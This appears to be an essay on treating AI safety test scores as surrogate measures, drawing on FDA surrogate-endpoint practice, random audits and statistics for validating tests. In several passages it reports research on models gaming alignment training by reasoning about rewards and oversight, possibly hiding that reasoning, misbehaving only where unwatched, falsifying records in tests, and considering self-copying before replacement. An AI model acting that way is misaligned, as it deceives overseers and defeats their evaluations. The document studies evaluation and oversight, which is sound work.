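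The risk that a surrogate measure will improve without the outcome it stands in for is greater in AI than in medicine. A drug company has to find a compound that changes the surrogate, whereas an AI developer can train on examples that resemble the tests until the score is as high as it wants. If the relation between test scores and deployment behaviour was estimated from changes made for other reasons, it may not hold for such training, which is a different kind of intervention.

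The fourth way involves an agent that benefits from a high score and works to get one, which may be a company that wants to release its model or the model itself. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that a model could pass alignment training by working out what earns rewards, without caring about users or rules. In a test with an impossible coding task, o3 reasoned about rewards or oversight in 62% of runs before the later stages of its training, which included alignment training, and in 58% afterwards. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, such reasoning fell from 55% to 3% and misbehaviour from 95% to under 1%. The researchers cannot yet tell whether the model became honest in that setting or learned to hide its reasoning about the test.

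Improving a model's test results does not always have such effects. When OpenAI found failures in a long-running agent that its own staff were using, it built new tests from them, and improving the model on these tests also made it behave more safely in real use. Jagadeesh and colleagues likewise found that training a model to show good traits improved its results on most of the other evaluations they tried. In both cases, the training examples or tests probably resembled real work closely enough that good behaviour was the easiest way to get a high score.

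Tests built from real incidents can include only misbehaviour that somebody noticed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a developer that repeatedly trains against the failures it catches may favour models that misbehave only where nobody is watching.

A partial safeguard is to reserve some tests, using them neither to train the model nor to choose between versions. If the core score rises by 6 points and the score on comparable reserved tests rises by 5, most of the gain probably extends beyond the core tests. If the reserved score rises by only 1 point, most of the gain is probably limited to the core tests. Kaur suggests that independent bodies should maintain the reserved tests and control access to them. The tests would still lose their value if a developer submitted version after version until one passed.

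In Schultzberg's example, the decision rule's average failure rate of 5% depends on many changes scoring well above the threshold. A team that revises each change until it just passes will release mostly borderline changes, for which the risk is close to 10%.

### Lost feedback and random audits

A developer that uses the rule to decide whether to ship, test or reject each change will soon have outcome data only for the changes it sends to trial. It will have none for the best-scoring changes, which it ships without a trial, even though the rule is supposed to limit the risk from those changes.

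Schultzberg proves that the remaining trials cannot test this limit. The proof constructs possible worlds that give the developer the same data on every change it still tests. In one world, all the changes it ships improve the outcome, and in another, none of them do. The developer can extend the old relation to high scores, but has no data to check whether it still holds there.

A simulation shows how serious this could be. From the seventh round of decisions onward, once a change's true gain in score passes 2 points, any further gain makes the outcome worse, as might happen if a team began to exploit the scoring. In each round, the developer considers 150 changes and ships about 19 on their scores alone. Before the seventh round, about 6% of shipped changes failed to improve the outcome. Afterwards 31% did, three times the promised limit of 10%. An alarm based on the remaining trials detected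 the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs, even though noise in the scores meant that some of the affected changes did go to trial.

The remedy is a random audit, in which the developer runs trials on a random sample of the changes it would otherwise ship without one. When Schultzberg's simulated developer audited 40% of these changes, the alarm detected the break in 96% of runs, typically within three or four rounds. The developer then went back to running trials on every change, which reduced bad releases after the break from 59 to 23 per run. Using the audits only to update the estimated relation left 31. After the break, no rule based on scores alone could have brought the risk below 21%.

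Even a few audits help. Suppose the developer approves 20 changes for the clinic based on their scores and audits 8 of them at random. It will stop trusting the scores if at least 2 of the 8 fail to reduce misbehaviour.

| Chance that any one approved change fails | Chance that at least 2 of the 8 audited changes fail |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6% |
| 30% | 74% |

Without audits, the developer would have no outcome data on the 20 changes in either case. The calculation assumes that changes fail independently of each other and that each trial correctly identifies a failure. In a clinic, where experts have to review the records, real audits would be slower and less certain.

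The developer has to choose which changes to audit at random. Auditing only the changes that worried it would probably overstate the failure rate among the rest, and auditing only the easy cases would understate it.

Audits need not delay a release, because the developer can give the new version to most users and keep a randomly chosen group on the old one for comparison. Since the developer would have released the change anyway, the audit exposes nobody to additional risk. Auditing a change that the rule rejects would add risk, because it would give users a version that had failed its safety tests. Replaying old conversations is a safer way to learn about rejected changes.

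Medical regulators rely on similar feedback, though not from random audits. For example, further trials led the FDA to revoke its approval of bevacizumab for breast cancer.

Developers monitor their models after release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and internal deployment, alongside fixed tests, simulated deployment and audits in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Monitoring can reveal that misbehaviour has become more common, but without a comparison group the developer cannot easily tell whether a new version of the model is responsible. Monitoring may also be getting less reliable. In tests of unreleased models, AISI found that several properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). An audit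 that uses the same monitors to count misbehaviour will miss whatever they miss, so people who know the domain need to check some of its records.

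## How much evidence would validate a core set of safety tests

Audits let a developer learn when its core tests are no longer trustworthy, but it first has to decide when to begin relying on them. Medical regulators make that decision for every surrogate, and they grade surrogates by the evidence behind them.

### Three grades of surrogate

The FDA and the US National Institutes of Health define the grades in a shared glossary, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016):

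- **Candidate.** Researchers are still evaluating whether the surrogate predicts a benefit to patients.
- **Reasonably likely.** The mechanism of the disease or epidemiology provides a strong rationale, but there is too little clinical data to show that the surrogate is valid.
- **Validated.** The mechanism is clear, and clinical data provide strong evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit.

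A surrogate's grade determines how a drug company can use it. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* quotes US law, which separates surrogates that are "known to predict clinical benefit" from those that are only reasonably likely to. The first kind can support ordinary approval with no further trial of the benefit, while the second can support accelerated approval, which obliges the company to run that trial.

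Surrogates are routine in both systems. The FDA approved 45% of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 on surrogate evidence, according to its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*. It may now be getting stricter. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) reports that the agency prefers clinical outcomes where they are feasible. In the draft, the agency also warns that the usual threshold for statistical significance may be too lenient for a drug that seemed unlikely to work before the trial.

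### Accelerated approval and its record

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS crisis, for drugs that treat serious diseases. The agency considers how severe and rare the disease is and whether patients have other treatments. In return for early approval, the company must run a confirmatory trial that measures the drug's benefit directly.

Companies often ran these trials late. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, report that by 2022, 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished trials had missed their original completion dates. Congress then allowed the FDA to require a trial to be underway before approval. Recruiting can be hard once the drug is on sale, especially for a trial in which some patients would receive a placebo. Under the FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining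 Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a trial generally counts as underway if it has begun enrolling patients, has a realistic completion date and is on course to meet it.

How often companies confirm a benefit depends on what counts as confirmation. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which half of all accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021 became full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* covers 133 cancer approvals that had reached a final decision, of which 102 (77%) became full approvals and 31 were withdrawn. That share is higher partly because it excludes undecided cases.

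Full approval does not always mean that patients benefited. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) summarises a study of 46 approved uses of cancer drugs, each with at least five years for a confirmatory trial. The FDA had converted 63% of them to full approval, but only 43% had shown a clinical benefit. Of all the conversions in the study, 40% were based on overall survival and 44% on progression-free survival, so many surrogates were confirmed by another surrogate.

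Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, counted patients instead of drugs. They estimated that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, had early access to new cancer drugs between 2012 and 2020. About 80% of them took a drug for a use that later won full approval, but only 45% took one shown to extend life for that use. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the years of life gained, so early access can be worth a great deal overall even if most approvals add little.

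*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their confirmatory trials soonest, so a late trial is a warning sign too. People whom Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed also thought a drug with a large effect on the surrogate was more likely to succeed.

### What health systems require before they pay

In many countries, a second body decides whether the health system should pay for an approved drug. These bodies have generally been more sceptical of surrogates than regulators. Many use a framework by Oriana Ciani and colleagues, which Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues (2025) describe in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*. It has three levels of evidence, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

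- **Level 3:** it is biologically plausible that the surrogate lies on the path to the outcome.
- **Level 2:** the surrogate and the outcome go together across patients.
- **Level 1:** in randomised trials, treatment effects on the surrogate go with treatment effects on the outcome.

Level 1, trial-level surrogacy, matters most. Trials may not qualify as level 1 if their disease, stage of treatment, drug class or comparison treatment differs from the one in the decision. For example, LDL cholesterol predicts cardiovascular deaths well for statins but less well for fibrates, another class of drugs that lower blood fats.

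There is no international agreement on how strong the relation must be. Germany's assessment institute and European guidance treat a trial-level correlation of at least 0.85 (an R² of about 0.72) as high, and also consider how precise the predictions are. In Germany, a surrogate that falls short of this standard may still count if the drug's effect on it exceeds the surrogate threshold effect.

The rate at which a patient's kidneys lose their filtering capacity clearly passes as a surrogate. In 66 trials, the R² between treatment effects on this rate over three years and effects on kidney failure and related outcomes was 0.97, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.00. Disease-free survival in HER2-positive breast cancer is a less certain surrogate because its R² of 0.85 is above the cut-off, but its interval extends down to 0.67.

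Researchers also have rules for reporting. SPIRIT-Surrogate adapts nine items of a standard checklist for trial plans, and CONSORT-Surrogate does the same for finished trials. Neither sets a standard of validity. But the researchers who developed them advise trial teams to record the true outcome even when a trial is too small to give a conclusive result on it, because the data may reveal harms and help others validate the surrogate later. AI developers could follow the same advice now by publishing which outcome each test stands in for, why they expect the link to hold, and what happened after release.

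### A graded scale for AI safety tests

No rule requires AI developers to validate their tests in this way. The scale below applies the medical grades to a core test set, from weakest evidence to strongest.

1. **Plausible mechanism.** There is reason to think that the same feature of a model drives its behaviour on the tests and in use.
2. **Correlation across models.** Models with better scores misbehave less in the domain.
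3. **Correlation of changes across releases.** When a release raises the score more, misbehaviour in the domain falls more.
4. **Prediction of a domain left out.** A relation estimated in some domains correctly predicts changes in others.

The first two kinds of evidence make a test set a "candidate". The third could make it "reasonably likely" for one domain if there are few releases, or "validated" if there are many and the relation is strong. The fourth has no real counterpart in medicine, because no regulator requires a surrogate to work for diseases nobody has studied.

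| Evidence | Examples so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible mechanism | Strengthening a "toxic character" inside a model increases misbehaviour on many unrelated tasks | Evidence that everyday failures in clinics or law offices have the same cause |
| Correlation across models | An average correlation of 0.54 between 37 behaviours, but about zero between refusal and truthfulness in another study | Rates from real use in each domain |
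| Correlation of changes | A correlation of about 0.35 between curated tests and real ChatGPT rates over three changes of model | More releases, and tests of honesty |
| Domain left out | Training on health conversations improved 17 of 19 evaluations outside health | Forecasts from test scores, checked against real use |

On this scale, a test of refusal in ordinary chat is between a candidate and a reasonably likely surrogate. A test of honesty is still a candidate, because the comparison with real ChatGPT rates covered only forbidden content.

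A test set that is reasonably likely to predict a model's behaviour in the clinic could support something like accelerated approval. The developer would release the new version to the clinic based on its test scores, but only if a confirmatory trial were already underway. The clinic would have agreed to share its records, experts would be ready to review them, and some doctors would keep using the old version for comparison. The trial would have to measure the model's misbehaviour in the clinic. Using a second set of safety tests instead would repeat the mistake of confirming one surrogate measure with another, as when progression-free survival is used to confirm a benefit inferred from tumour shrinkage.

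But the case for early release is often weaker in AI than in medicine. A patient with an untreatable cancer may die while waiting for a trial, whereas a clinic waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one. Waiting does more harm if the old model has a dangerous fault that the new one corrects. Governments face a similar choice about AI in general. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable.

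### How many releases are enough?

In the earlier example of the clinic, the developer simply knew the R² between changes in its core score and changes in misbehaviour. A real developer has to estimate it. Suppose it has records of 12 releases, each compared with the version it replaced, and the correlation between gains in score and falls in misbehaviour is 0.8. To find a 95% interval, statisticians first convert the correlation r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

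z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.8 / 0.2) = 1.10

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.33 for 12 releases. The interval for z is 1.10 ± 1.96 × 0.33, or 0.45 to 1.75. Converting back gives a correlation between 0.42 and 0.94, so R² lies between about 0.17 and 0.89.

That range is too wide to decide whether to release the new version. With the figures from the earlier example and a risk limit of 10%, the score would have to rise by about 2.3 points if R² were 0.89, but by nearly 9 points if it were 0.17. The new version gained 6 points, so it could be released at the higher R² but would have to go to trial at the lower one.

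Measurement error is part of the problem. With the earlier figures and 50,000 clinic records reviewed for each version, it shrinks a correlation to about 0.87 of its true size, so an observed correlation of 0.80 suggests a true one of about 0.92. The table shows what the developer would typically see with different records if the true correlation is 0.92.

| Past changes | Clinic records per version | Typical observed correlation | 95% interval |
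|---|---|---|---|
| 12 releases | 5,000 | 0.51 | −0.10 to 0.84 |
| 12 releases | 50,000 | 0.80 | 0.42 to 0.94 |
| 12 releases | No measurement error | 0.92 | 0.74 to 0.98 |
| 24 releases | 50,000 | 0.80 | 0.59 to 0.91 |
| 50 releases | 50,000 | 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| 40 small variants | 50,000 | 0.39 | 0.09 to 0.63 |

With only 5,000 records for each version, the developer could not rule out that the score and the misbehaviour rate are unrelated. But 50,000 records on each side of 12 comparisons add up to 1.2 million, far more than experts could read. An LLM judge would have to assess most of them, with experts checking a sample from every version.

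Replaying the same requests with both versions would also help, because some requests are hard for any model and their effect cancels out when the versions are compared. If half of the old version's failures recur in the new one, replaying halves the error variance. More releases would also narrow the interval, but a developer that releases a model every month would need more than four years to collect 50, and by then the oldest might no longer resemble the newest.

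Training variants would provide data faster than releases. The developer could train 40 versions with slightly different examples or rewards and replay clinic requests with all of them, including versions too risky to release. The last row of the table shows the result if these variants differ only a third as much as releases do. Noise then hides most of the relation, and 40 variants provide less information than 12 releases. If the variants differed as much as releases do, the interval would be 0.65 to 0.89. The developer should therefore make the variants differ widely and include some that behave badly. It would still need a few real releases to check that they follow the same relation as the variants.

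Suppose an assessor applied the German cut-off and required the lower end of the interval to be above 0.85. A developer that observed a correlation of 0.95 would need 15 changes to meet this standard, but one that observed 0.90 would need 86.

### From one domain to every domain

Even 86 changes measured in the clinic would validate the tests only for the clinic. To make a claim about other domains, the developer would need a sample of them. It could list the ways its customers use the model, choose some at random, and measure misbehaviour in each before and after several releases. It would then estimate how changes in test results relate to changes in misbehaviour in some of the domains, and use that relation to predict the changes in the rest.

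A prediction should count as a success only if it is useful. A very wide interval will nearly always contain the result, and a forecast of no change is often close when little has changed. The developer should therefore decide in advance how accurate a prediction must be, and require it to be more accurate than a forecast of no change.

Success in a few domains is weak evidence about the rest. The earlier calculation for test prompts with no failures also applies to domains chosen at random. At 95% confidence, it gives the largest share of failing domains that a perfect result leaves open:

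| Domains left out, all predicted successfully | Share of domains that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Adding domains also does not replace adding releases. Twelve releases measured in 20 domains give 240 pairs of effects, but those pairs come from only 12 changes to the model. If one release was unusual, it may have been unusual in every domain.

For domains that do not exist yet, the developer would still have to rely on a plausible mechanism.

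### Can tests of the model alone support claims about its use?

Some researchers think that no amount of testing on the model alone could be enough. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the software around it, including its instructions and tools, and C is the context, including the users and the oversight they provide. (Their S is not the core score.) They imagine two clinics that use the same model. In one, doctors' questions go straight to the model. In the other, the software makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The clinics would get different behaviour, but any test of the model alone would give them the same result.

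The evidence offered for this is an experiment on three models and four sets of instructions, using 180 transcripts. Trained raters scored from 0 to 2 how well the answers helped users check them. Instructions to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, but GPT-4o scored 0.33 with every set of instructions. A developer could add a fixed correction to its test results if the instructions helped every model equally, but in this experiment the effect depended on the model.

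The argument is sound within its limits, but changes in a surrogate's score only need to predict changes in behaviour. A developer comparing two versions of a model for one clinic can check this while holding the software and users nearly constant. Vishwarupe and colleagues allow for this case, saying that tests of the model cannot determine behaviour unless the software and context are fixed or irrelevant. The experiment is also small, with 15 transcripts for each combination of model and instructions. Their objection is much stronger against a claim about every domain, because each customer builds different software. A sample of domains should therefore include different software as well as different subjects.

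Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, make a related argument against tests that describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Such a test might tell the model that it will be replaced tomorrow and ask whether it would copy itself. A real agent would have to work this out from emails, chat messages and files, and it could act in many ways that the test does not offer. Bugaud's finding that models often help with harms they can recognise also suggests that a model's answers may not predict its behaviour. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that it is still an open empirical question whether such answers predict how agents behave. A record of past changes could answer that question for a particular test, and tests that put agents to work in realistic settings avoid much of the problem.

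Other researchers want to keep testing models but tie the tests to real use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates, which treat a rare kind of request like a common one. They propose multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make such requests:

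estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

In one example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate, so its failure rate was about twice as high for hate. Requests involving hate were also nearly three times as common in WildChat, which makes the estimated frequency of those failures about six times as high. Comparing estimated frequencies helps a developer decide which failures to work on first, provided the developer also considers how serious each one is.

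The formula still requires validation because it assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts of the same type, which is the same assumption that has to be justified to use a surrogate. Frequencies from public chat may also be wrong for a clinic, where a question about a lethal dose can be routine. Replaying the clinic's own requests avoids both problems, but this is possible only where the model already has users.

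Petrova and Burden make the opposite proposal, which is to run fewer tests and use them as proxies for the rest. The best argument for this is practical, because tests of the model alone are cheap, anyone can repeat them, and they allow comparisons between companies, whereas every deployment is different. A developer can also afford to run such tests on all 40 of its training variants, which makes it much easier to collect the record that validation requires.

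Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that this puts comparability ahead of validity. They would test every model inside the same few kinds of software, which keeps the results comparable while bringing the tests closer to real use. That seems a reasonable compromise, although it makes each test more expensive and still leaves out the users. A proxy's low cost is also no evidence that it works. Until a developer has compared changes in its few scores with changes in real behaviour, it can use the scores to choose which versions to put through a trial, but not as a substitute for the trial.
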